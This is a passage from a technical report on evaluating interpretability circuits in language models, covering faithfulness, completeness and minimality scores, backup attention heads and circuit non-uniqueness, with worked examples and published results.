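A circuit scores above 1 when it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen if the ablation disables nodes that push towards the wrong answer. If a second circuit in the worked example left out such nodes and reached a logit difference of 4.6, it would score 4.1 / 3.5 = 1.17.

Wang and colleagues found two heads of this kind in GPT-2 small and called them negative name movers. The heads attend to a name and lower its logit, and ablating them widens the right name's logit lead over the wrong one. They speculate that the heads help the model hedge, which would lower its loss when it is wrong. They included the two heads in their circuit because the model uses them, even though they make the right answer less likely.

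Gao and Gao (2026) report a much larger overshoot in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied how language models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. Their metric is the log probability of the right label minus that of the other label. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, the metric averaged 0.55 for labels like "foo" and 1.14 for rarer made-up words like "zorp". The table shows how far the metric moved from these values when they kept only some of the heads and resampled the rest.

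| Heads kept | Labels like "foo" | Labels like "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.69 | −0.95 |
| 79 chosen heads | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| 189 chosen heads | +0.89 | +1.26 |

With mean ablation, the 189 heads exceeded the intact model by even more, 0.93 and 1.62. The resampling figures would give them a normalized score of (0.89 + 0.69) / 0.69, or about 2.3, for the first kind of label and a similar score for the second.

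This happens because the omitted heads in the late layers act on balance as what Gao and Gao call brakes, which lower the logit of the label the model saw most recently. When Gao and Gao ablated the 24 main brakes in the otherwise intact model, its average lead nearly tripled, but it also became biased towards whichever label came last. A circuit without enough brakes can therefore score better than the model on average while lacking part of what the model does.

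The test was also fairly lenient. Gao and Gao ablated heads only at the last token, where the model gives its answer, so the model could process the examples as usual. The result shows that the 189 heads can read out the answer, but not that they can store the examples. A control with random heads was also essential. When Gao and Gao took the averages from ordinary text, both an earlier set of 67 heads and a random set of the same size lost the entire lead, so this version of the test could not distinguish a good circuit from a bad one.

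Whether 1.2 is a better score than 0.9 depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness both to find the parts that help with a task and to find all the parts that affect it, including harmful ones. They propose a separate measure for each goal. If f(Cₖ) is the normalized score of a circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges, then

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

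with k running from 0 to 1. In practice, they estimate both from ten circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards high scores at every size. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero only if the score is 1 at every size. An explanation of what the model does should have a low CMD, because exceeding the model is as much of an error as falling short of it.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the CPR and CMD diverge. For Gemma-2-2B on a set of difficult science questions, the CPR was 1.0017, which looks almost perfect, but the CMD was 0.0547. Circuits of some sizes scored above the model and others scored below it, and these errors cancelled out in the CPR.

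Zhang and colleagues also computed normalized scores for four IOI circuits under three kinds of ablation. The first circuit consists of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified, and the other three come from automatic methods that select edges.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads, chosen by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
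| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The Edge Pruning circuit exceeds the model by almost half under mean ablation but matches it almost exactly under resample ablation. An overshoot can therefore depend on the replacement values as well as on the nodes the researcher left out. The ranking of the circuits also changes, with Edge Pruning's faithfulness closest to 1 under resample ablation and furthest from 1 under mean ablation.

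### Averages that hide disagreement

All these scores compare averages over many prompts, so a circuit can match the model on average while differing from it on every prompt. Suppose there are two prompts, m(∅) is 0, and the model has a logit difference of 4 on both. A circuit with a logit difference of 8 on the first prompt and 0 on the second also averages 4, so it scores exactly 1 even though it favors neither answer on the second prompt.

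Computing a score for each prompt before averaging, as in *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), does not solve the problem. The two scores are 2 and 0, and their average is again 1. This method also gives great weight to prompts on which the denominator is close to zero. Computing NDF for each prompt does reveal the disagreement, because the circuit is off by the model's entire lead on both prompts and so scores 0 on each.

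Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the IOI circuit's faithfulness scores on individual prompts could span up to 50 percentage points. Scores were also systematically higher when the subject's name came before the indirect object's in the first clause. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. Breaking scores down by template or sentence form is also useful, because scores that are too high in one group can offset scores that are too low in another. Zhang and colleagues found that circuits can have high average scores even when they fail to reproduce most of the model's mistakes.

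### Other measures with the same name

Some researchers use "faithfulness" for measures that do not involve the logit difference. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, with only eight MLP neurons per layer active at a time. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They define faithfulness as the probability of "eat" with all neurons outside the circuit set to zero, divided by its probability in the full model. A circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of 0.95.

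A probability ratio of 0.95 makes the circuit look closer to the full model than it would on a logit scale. The probability of "eat" fell from 0.98 to about 0.93, which lowers its odds against all other words from 49:1 to about 13.5:1. The log odds fell from 3.9 to 2.6, so the circuit retains only about two thirds of the model's preference on that scale. A probability close to 1 hardly changes until the lead of "eat" over other words has shrunk considerably. The ratio also cannot exceed 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02, so it barely rises even if a circuit favors "eat" much more strongly than the full model does.

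Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, note that other researchers, including the developers of ACDC, measure faithfulness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's:

KL = Σₜ p_M(t) · log( p_M(t) / p_C(t) )

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, where p_M(t) is the probability the full model gives the token and p_C(t) is the probability the circuit gives it. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose the model gives the right verb a probability of 0.6, the wrong verb 0.2, and a third token 0.2, while the circuit gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The right verb is three times as likely as the wrong one in both cases, so the logit difference is the same and the normalized score is 1. The KL divergence is 0.33, because the circuit ranks the third token highest.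 KL divergence is the stricter measure of whether the circuit behaves like the model, but it also counts differences unrelated to the task.

The table lists the main definitions. In the fourth row, m(corrupt) is the full model's performance on the corrupted prompts.

| Definition of faithfulness | Formula | Ideal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | absolute value of F(M) − F(C) | 0 | Wang and colleagues |
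| Plain ratio | F(C) / F(M) | 1 | Miller and colleagues |
| Normalized ratio | (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)) | 1 | Marks and colleagues, Arora and colleagues |
| Normalized ratio, corrupted baseline | (m(C) − m(corrupt)) / (m(M) − m(corrupt)) | 1 | *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* |
| Average of single-prompt ratios | normalized ratio for each prompt, then the average | 1 | *Same Task, Different Circuits* |
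| Probability ratio | P(C) / P(M) for the predicted token | 1 | Korznikov and colleagues |
| KL divergence | Σₜ p_M(t) · log( p_M(t) / p_C(t) ) | 0 | The developers of ACDC |

A faithfulness of 0.1 is therefore close to ideal under two of these definitions and very poor under the other five. Even two normalized ratios are comparable only if they use the same metric, replacement values and baseline.

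### What a high score establishes

Under Marks and colleagues' definition, a score near 1 supports the claim that, on prompts like those in the test set, the nodes in C are enough to produce the full model's average value of m while all other nodes stay at their means. The threshold for "near 1" is a matter of convention. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between clean and corrupted performance. By that standard, Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit would pass with the mean-ablation score of 0.956 that Zhang and colleagues report, but fail with the resample score of 0.644.

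The sufficiency claim covers a circuit's nodes but not the edges between them. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits for copying a token from earlier in the prompt, in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Keeping every outgoing edge of the chosen nodes, rather than only those in the circuit, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A feature circuit that passes Marks and colleagues' faithfulness test may therefore have the wrong edges even if its features are right.

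More than one circuit can score highly on faithfulness for the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task, using prompts with rarer or more common tokens. The circuits differed in their edges, but those found with one kind of token generally also worked on the others. When two sets of nodes are each sufficient, the intact model may rely on either or both. According to *Slaying the Hydra*, faithfulness shows how much performance a circuit can support, but not how much the intact model depends on it. Researchers have to ablate the circuit itself to measure that dependence.

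## Completeness as a test of necessity

Wang and colleagues show why faithfulness is not enough by describing a model that runs two separate but identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel. The model combines their results with a logical OR, so either one is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit that consists only of C₁ is then perfectly faithful, but it leaves out half of the mechanism, and switching off C₁ would not change the model's behaviour.

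### Backup heads

GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. The last step of the IOI circuit relies on three attention heads, the name movers, which attend to the indirect object and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other late heads made up for the loss. They called the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the ablation backup name movers, though only four of these closely resemble the regular ones. The ablation also made both negative name movers suppress the right name less strongly, and one began to promote it.

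*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a similar result. Removing the three name movers lowered the correct name's lead, originally 2.57, by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favors networks with backup components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the predicted token's logit, and some late MLP layers that normally lower that logit lowered it less.

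*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes that backups switch on at all. Working mainly with true/false questions in four models, they weakened the signal of an important node in steps and measured how much each later node contributed to the answer. If backups switched on, their contribution would stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then rise. Instead, it changed roughly linearly for 68 of the 81 later nodes they tested. For 52 of these, the slope was negative, so the node helped more as the signal weakened. The ones they highlight worked against the right answer in the intact model, and did so less as the signal weakened. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also changed roughly linearly, all with negative slopes. On this view, much of what looks like repair is existing opposition getting weaker. The other three heads do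 not fit, so this may not be the whole explanation.

Under either account, the usual ways of choosing nodes can miss backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that measuring each node separately in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant node. Its method measures each head's ablation effect with and without the name movers, then ranks the heads by how much the effect increases when the name movers are missing. The documented backups rank near the top, but not when the researchers instead remove three other heads whose removal does comparable damage. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage their removal does.

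### The subset criterion

To catch omissions like these, Wang and colleagues require the circuit and the model to respond alike when both lose the same nodes. A circuit C is complete if the incompleteness score

|F(C\K) − F(M\K)|

is small for every subset K of C. Here F is the average logit difference, C\K is the circuit without K, and M\K is the full model without K. If K is empty, the score is the faithfulness gap |F(C) − F(M)|.

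Suppose the model in the OR example has an average logit difference of 4 with either sub-circuit and 0 with neither. For the circuit C₁, the faithfulness gap is |4 − 4| = 0. Removing K = C₁ leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still has C₂, so the incompleteness score is |0 − 4| = 4. Adding C₂ to the circuit reduces the score to 0, because removing any K then leaves the same sub-circuits in both the circuit and the model.

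The difficulty is the number of subsets. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ of them, or about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues looked for bad cases in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They removed one whole class of heads at a time, such as all the name movers.
- They built up K greedily. At each step, they drew ten random heads from the rest of the circuit and added the one that made the incompleteness score largest.

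The first two methods produced only small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, by coincidence.) These subsets usually mix heads with different functions. One contains two name movers, two heads that help detect the repeated name, and one that tracks the preceding token. The search therefore shows that the circuit is missing something, but gives little indication of what.

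Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit that leaves out the backup and negative name movers, among other heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so the worse explanation would look better if judged by faithfulness alone. The gap is probably smaller in part because, without the negative name movers, nothing reduces the right name's lead. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete, because the model then did much better than the circuit. The greedy search found similarly large scores for both circuits, so it is too demanding a test to separate a fairly good circuit from a poor one.

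### The complement-based score

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, objected that nobody can compute the subset criterion in full and that random subsets approximate it poorly. The IOI results support the second point, because random subsets did not reveal a gap of 3.09. Following earlier work on pruning, they instead remove the whole circuit and measure how well the rest of the model does the task. If the circuit is complete, performance should fall to about chance. Circuits from older methods often failed this test because the model still did the task adequately without them.

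Marks and colleagues use the same idea, but with the scale of their faithfulness score:

completeness(C) = (m(M\C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M\C) is the average of the task metric when the researcher sets all nodes in C to their means and keeps everything else. The completeness score is therefore the faithfulness of the complement. In the running example, the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0 and the empty circuit 0.5. If 0.85 remains after the researcher ablates the circuit, then

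completeness(C) = (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.10

Without the circuit, the rest of the model retains a tenth of the full model's improvement over the empty circuit.

The name is misleading because a low completeness score is good. The ideal score is 0, and a score of 1 means that ablating the circuit made no difference. Arora and colleagues describe a perfect circuit as one with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. They also use "completeness" in an unrelated sense, to mean that their attribution method conserves total attribution from layer to layer.

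Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the opposite scale in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They measure how far the model's predictions move when they remove the circuit, so a higher value is better. The version by Marks and colleagues has become the usual one for SAE features, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the standard protocol.

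In the agreement experiments of Marks and colleagues, ablating only a few features eliminated Pythia-70M's ability to choose the right verb, even with all SAE errors left in place. This can happen because a computation that needs several steps fails when any one is removed. For the same reason, a circuit can have a low score and still be missing features.

### From every subset to a single one

The newer score is a special case of the older criterion. If K is the whole circuit, C\K is the empty circuit and M\K is the complement, so the incompleteness score becomes

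|F(C\C) − F(M\C)| = |F(∅) − F(M\C)|

F and m are both averages of the logit difference, so with the same prompts and replacement values, this is |m(M\C) − m(∅)|, the absolute value of the numerator in the completeness score. In the running example it is |0.5 − 0.85| = 0.35, and dividing by 3.5 gives 0.10 again.

A circuit with |C| nodes has 2^|C| subsets, and the completeness score checks only one of them. For a circuit of 100 features, that is one out of about 10³⁰. The test needs no search and always gives the same result for the same data, but it does not measure how the model behaves when only part of the circuit is missing.

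### A backup that the score misses

Suppose a model does the task according to the rule

output = a AND (b OR d)

For example, feature a might detect a plural subject, while features b and d each turn this information into a preference for the plural verb. Every node is 1 when the researcher keeps it and 0 when they ablate it. The proposed circuit, C = {a, b}, omits the backup d.

The full model outputs 1 and the empty circuit outputs 0. The circuit alone also outputs 1, because it contains both a and b, so its faithfulness is (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1. The complement contains only d, which has no effect without a, so the completeness score is (0 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0. Both scores are perfect, but the omission is still detectable with the subset criterion, as the table shows.

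| K | Output of C\K | Output of M\K | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {a} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {b} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {a, b} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only K = {b} reveals the backup, because the circuit fails without b while the model still works using d. The completeness score corresponds to the last row, where removing a stops the computation whether or not b has a backup.

The IOI circuit has a similar structure. Its name movers depend on earlier heads that direct them away from the repeated name, and the backups presumably depend on those heads too. If a researcher ablates the earlier heads along with the name movers, the backups no longer receive information about which name to copy, so a circuit that omits the backups could still get a low completeness score.

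This example is consistent with a theoretical result of Chen, Yang and colleagues, who divide circuits into AND gates, OR gates and gates that add up their inputs. They conclude that the smallest circuit with optimal completeness must include all inputs to every OR gate, but only one input to each AND gate. That rule would put d in the circuit, but for simplicity they assume that each gate feeds directly into the output. Here the OR gate feeds into an AND gate, and the single node a is enough for a perfect completeness score without d.

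Their experiments confirm that OR gates matter in practice. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, as expected of backups, and removing one input barely changed the model's predictions. Most methods for finding circuits start from a normal run and damage one connection at a time, so they tend to miss such inputs. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore combine this with the reverse procedure, which starts from a run on a corrupted prompt and repairs one connection at a time. For the same number of connections, removing the resulting circuits did noticeably more damage on all three tasks tested, while faithfulness stayed about the same. In the example above, though, even the combination could miss d, because damaging d alone has no effect while b works, and repairing d alone has no effect while a is corrupted.

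Another possible check is to remove the first circuit and search for a second. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. After removing each circuit's connections, it found no other circuit with meaningful faithfulness. This is good evidence against a fully separate backup circuit like C₂ in the first example, but much weaker evidence against a backup like d. Since d cannot do the task once a is gone, the new search will not find it. Finding d requires removing b and leaving a in place, which is how *Conditional Co-Ablation* searches for the backup name movers.

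### Dependence on the replacement values

A completeness score near 0 supports the claim that the model needs the circuit as a whole on prompts like those in the test set, in the sense that when all of the circuit's nodes are fixed at their means, the remaining nodes do hardly better than the empty circuit. The claim depends on using means as the replacement values, because they remove more information on some prompts than on others.

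Ahmad and colleagues make this point by placing every replacement value on one scale. Let a be a node's activation on a prompt, a′ its activation on the partner prompt, and p the midpoint between them. A replacement value v then corresponds to the dose

λ = 2(v − p) / (a − a′)

At λ = 1 the node has its normal value, at λ = 0 it favours neither answer, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value, which favours the wrong answer. For the plural feature in the earlier example, with activations of 6 and 0 and a mean of 3, mean ablation gives a dose of 0. But if the activations on a pair of prompts are 5 and 4 and the mean is still 3, the midpoint is 4.5 and the dose on the plural prompt is 2(3 − 4.5) / 1 = −3. Mean ablation then makes the subject look more singular than it does in the singular prompt.

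On a balanced dataset, such errors roughly cancel out in the average dose, but not for individual pairs. Pairs on which the node carries little information receive the most extreme doses. A low completeness score can therefore reflect damage from misleading values as well as lost information. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe can raise the score, because the complement performs better when ablating the circuit weakens their opposition. So a completeness score of 0.3 does not mean that the complement was responsible for 30% of the intact model's performance.

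### Necessary sets with dispensable members

Even when the model needs a circuit as a whole, it may not need each of its nodes. In a AND (b OR d), the circuit {a, b} has a perfect completeness score of 0, although the model works equally well without b. Adding an irrelevant node would not change the score. Even a circuit that contains every node in the model has a score of 0, because its complement is empty. Wang and colleagues use a separate criterion, minimality, to rule out unnecessary nodes.

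In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) identified three connections for IOI in GPT-2 and set them to zero, leaving the rest of the model intact.

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The set as a whole is clearly necessary, but the model can do without any one of the three connections. This is unexpected because they form a single chain from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, so removing one connection should normally do as much damage as removing two. The accuracy of 31% without these connections is also well below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, so the model tends to pick the wrong name.

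A low score also doesn't show that the circuit is the only one of its kind. In the same paper, Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for circuits that do the task on their own, leave the rest of the model unable to do it, and overlap as little as possible. They found two for IOI, which had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each circuit had an accuracy of 100%, while each complement had an accuracy of about 46%, close to guessing. The second circuit's complement failed even though it contains more than 90% of the first circuit. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the many other connections in the complement interfere with the first circuit. Because the search selected for circuits whose complements failed, the complements' low accuracy is also partly a product of the method.

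### Comparison with random sets and other tasks

Ablating any large set of nodes is likely to damage a model, whatever the task. The completeness score has no correction for this, so Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of other nodes of the same size and the same mix of types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

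Comparing chosen features with random ones matters for SAE features too, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) shows for tasks that a model learns from examples in the prompt. On one task, ablating nine chosen features at the last token reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine random features of similar frequency and strength reduced it to 93.6% on average. Li and Subramani's formula, for which a high value is good, gives a necessity of (93.6 − 18.4) / 100, or about 0.75. On another task, the model's accuracy was 95.7% without five chosen features and 98.3% without five random ones. The chosen features had a statistically significant effect on both tasks, but most of the model's performance depended on them only in the first.

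A set can also be necessary for a task because it is necessary for nearly everything. Li and Subramani tested this by ablating the circuit for one task and measuring accuracy on another. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks chosen with integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuit for a different task. Such circuits pass a necessity test but reveal little about how the model does the task. Circuits of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B were much more specific: the average difference was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy.

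## What the two scores say together

Researchers measure faithfulness and completeness in separate runs of the model, but in the simplest case the second score follows from the first. Suppose that each node i raises the average logit difference by a fixed amount gᵢ whenever the researcher keeps it, regardless of which other nodes are present. For any set S of kept nodes, the task metric is then

m(S) = m(∅) + Σᵢ∈S gᵢ

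Every node belongs either to the circuit or to its complement, so their separate improvements over the empty circuit add up to the full model's improvement, m(M) − m(∅). Dividing by this total gives

faithfulness(C) + completeness(C) = 1

In an additive model, the faithfulness and completeness scores always sum to 1, so a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 has a completeness score of 0.2, and the second test adds no information. This holds even when a circuit outperforms the model. If its faithfulness is 1.17 because the omitted nodes push towards the wrong verb, those nodes do worse on their own than the empty circuit, and the completeness score is −0.17.

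### Sums above and below 1

Nodes in real models interact, and the sum of the scores measures the interaction between the circuit as a whole and everything outside it:

faithfulness(C) + completeness(C) − 1 = (m(C) + m(M\C) − m(M) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness is the improvement from adding the circuit to a fully ablated model, as a share of the improvement from restoring the full model. One minus the completeness score is the share gained by adding the circuit to its complement. If the two scores sum to more than 1, the circuit adds less when the complement is present, so the two are partly redundant. If they sum to less than 1, the circuit adds more when the complement is present, so each depends on the other.

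In the running example, the scores are 0.80 and 0.10, which add up to 0.90. The circuit alone raises the logit difference by 2.8, from 0.5 to 3.3. Adding the circuit to its complement raises it by 3.15, from 0.85 to 4.0. The extra 0.35, a tenth of the total rise from 0.5 to 4.0, appears only when both are present. This suggests a mild dependence between them, though on a small test set a deviation of 0.10 could also be noise.

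The table gives the four extreme patterns. Each network has two nodes, a and b, which equal 1 when kept and 0 when ablated, and the circuit is always {a}.

| Network | Faithfulness | Completeness score | Sum | Role of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output = a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Sufficient and necessary |
| output = a OR b | 1 | 1 | 2 | Sufficient but not necessary |
| output = a AND b | 0 | 0 | 0 | Necessary but not sufficient |
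| output = b | 0 | 1 | 1 | Irrelevant |

The first and second networks have the same faithfulness, and the first and third have the same completeness, so both scores are needed to tell the three apart. The complement {b} always has the same two scores in reverse order. In the OR and AND networks, the circuit and its complement therefore score the same, and the scores are no basis for preferring either. If 50 features score (1, 1), those 50 are enough for the task, but so are all the other features together.

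A sum of 1 does not prove that a model is additive, because redundancy and dependence can cancel out. Chen, Yang and colleagues describe a toy network that has both:

output = (a AND b) + (d OR e)

The full network outputs 2 and the empty circuit outputs 0, which gives these scores for four possible circuits:

| Circuit | Output of circuit | Output of complement | Faithfulness | Completeness score | Sum |
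|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, d} | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| {a, d, e} | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| {a, d} | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| {a, b, d, e} | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The circuit {a, d} contains half of each gate, so it fails to complete the AND and duplicates the OR, and the two deviations cancel. The first row is the smallest circuit with perfect faithfulness, and the second is the smallest with a perfect completeness score. A search that rewards only faithfulness and small size would stop at the first row and omit e.

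Chen, Yang and colleagues also looked for such gates in GPT-2 small on the IOI task by removing one or two inputs to the same node. For some nodes, removing the second input did about as much further damage as removing the first, as expected if the inputs add up. These additive gates contributed more to the output than the AND and OR gates did. The two scores may therefore often carry much of the same information, but the second test is worthwhile because there are exceptions.

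Neuroscientists face the same problem when they remove neurons from simulated brains. Using simulations of the fly nervous system, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) measure in *ApproxBrain* how much the damage from two removals together exceeds the sum of their separate effects. If the two removals are the circuit and its complement, this excess is the numerator of the equation above. For pairs of neurons, they average positive and negative values separately so that redundancy and dependence cannot cancel. Researchers could do the same for pairs of features within a circuit, though the number of pairs grows with the square of the circuit's size.

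### Interactions in measured scores

The sum also depends on the scale of the task metric. Suppose a circuit contributes 3 to the logit difference and its complement contributes 1, so that the full model has 4 and the empty circuit 0. Faithfulness is then 0.75 and the completeness score is 0.25, which add up to 1. If the researcher instead uses the probability of the right verb, with only two verbs to choose from, the metric is 0.953 for the circuit, 0.731 for the complement, 0.982 for the full model and 0.5 for the empty circuit. The same circuit now has a faithfulness of 0.94 and a completeness score of 0.48. These add up to 1.42, which makes the circuit look redundant, but only because probabilities flatten out near 1.

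Korznikov and colleagues score circuits by probability ratios. They extended their study of a small model trained on children's stories to 16 prompts. With 20 neurons per circuit, faithfulness averaged 1.01 and the median completeness score was 0.12, meaning that removing the circuit typically cut the predicted word's probability to about an eighth of its original value. For some prompts, such as those where the model predicts "mirror" or "read" next, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but removing it left much of the probability intact. They attribute this to redundant pathways. That is plausible, but the use of probabilities could also account for part of the high completeness scores on these prompts. Measuring logit differences would help to settle the question.

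Wu and Barez found the opposite pattern in circuits for single multiple-choice questions. The complements all had low NDF scores, and so did many of the circuits, which suggests that neither could do the task alone. But NDF is also 0 when a circuit exceeds the model by more than the model exceeds the baseline, so two low scores do not always mean that both the circuit and its complement performed badly. On two of the datasets, the complements scored between 0.1 and 0.2, about the same as random circuits. A complement's low score is weak evidence that the circuit is necessary if removing almost any set of connections would have broken the model.

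The term "redundancy" can also cause confusion. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) applies SAEs to a model trained on single-cell biological data. In all 20 pairs of related features tested, ablating both features changed later features by less than the sum of their separate effects, and triples fell further short. The paper calls this redundancy, but as this report uses the terms, it is closer to dependence. When two features are redundant, ablating either one does little damage but ablating both does a lot, as with the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. When two features form a chain, ablating either one does most of the damage that ablating both would. Both cases violate additivity, but they shift the sum of the scores in opposite directions.

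### Circuit size and minimality

The whole model has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, while the empty circuit has faithfulness 0 and completeness 1. Adding nodes until the circuit is the whole model takes the scores from one pair to the other, so they are informative only alongside the number of nodes. Arora and colleagues therefore lower the selection threshold step by step, plot both scores against circuit size, and look for the smallest circuit that does well on both. In the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues, faithfulness approached its final value at smaller circuit sizes than completeness did, as one would expect if a growing circuit first includes one working pathway and only later the alternatives.

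Adding irrelevant features to a circuit changes neither score, so size alone does not show which nodes are superfluous. *ApproxBrain* gives an example from a simulation of fly walking, in which a published circuit of 148 neurons is sufficient and sets of 221 neurons that contain it score the same. But removing one or two neurons from the 148 always made the circuit fail, though the researchers never removed the input or output neurons.

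Wang and colleagues address the problem with a third criterion, minimality. For every node v in the circuit, there must be a set K of other circuit nodes such that removing v after K makes a large difference:

minimality score = |F(C\(K ∪ {v})) − F(C\K)|

The test needs the set K because a backup makes no difference while the main component works. In the network a AND (b OR d), removing b from the full circuit {a, b, d} changes nothing. If K = {d}, so that d is already removed, removing b drops the output from 1 to 0, and b passes. A feature with no effect scores 0 for every K and fails.

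All 26 heads in the IOI circuit passed, each changing the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value, or about 0.036. For most heads, choosing K from heads with the same function was enough, but some required a more careful choice. This is good evidence that every head in the circuit has some effect. The test is lenient, though, because Wang and colleagues could look for a favourable K for each head, and they acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

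Minimality also does not test nodes outside the circuit. The incomplete circuit {a, b} already has perfect faithfulness and completeness scores, and it passes the minimality test too, because removing b stops the output when d is not in the circuit.

### More than one passing circuit

Two different circuits can pass the tests for the same task. The two IOI circuits, for example, shared only 96 connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence that this is common. They found 75 copying circuits by running three searches per model under each of five conditions, which differed in how common the tokens were. Each circuit outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of connections. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% (one correct answer out of 225) in the other six.

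The circuits still differed considerably. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits found under the same condition. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on the prompts from another search, its accuracy hardly changed, with average ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 depending on the model. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

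These circuits partly overlap. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Connections found in only one condition achieved 0% accuracy by themselves, and only 1–2% of them reappeared in all three searches. Removing any one circuit therefore removes many of the connections it shares with the others, which would explain why the model fails each time. The failures do not show that the model needs the connections found in only one circuit.

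Such tests might miss real differences. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized pair, and confirmed that the rules used different components. The same procedure then found circuits that differed in both function and structure. The results may also depend on the replacement method. The main results use resample ablation, but under mean ablation the connections common to all five conditions fail when used alone in the three largest models. The study covers connections between heads and MLP blocks, so it does not show whether circuits of SAE features vary as much.

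Part of the variation comes from the search. When either of two inputs to an OR gate is enough, a method that searches for a small, faithful circuit can keep one and discard the other, and which one it keeps depends on the starting conditions. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this by generating 30 IOI circuits from different random seeds with Edge Pruning. For circuits of about 1,000 connections, two circuits from the standard version differed in about 90 more connections, on average, than two from their version, which also looks for alternative inputs. A better search can therefore reduce the variation, though theirs did not eliminate it.

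The number of passing circuits also depends on how strict the threshold is. In the fly simulation, Mahdavi and colleagues found only one smallest circuit when they allowed an average loss of 0.05, but others of 148 or 149 neurons when they allowed 0.10. Anyone who claims that a circuit is unique should therefore give the scores another circuit would need to pass.

### Features from another training run

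Circuits of SAE features have a second source of ambiguity, because the dictionary is not unique. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds can learn different features, so the nodes of a circuit built from one dictionary may have no counterparts in the other.

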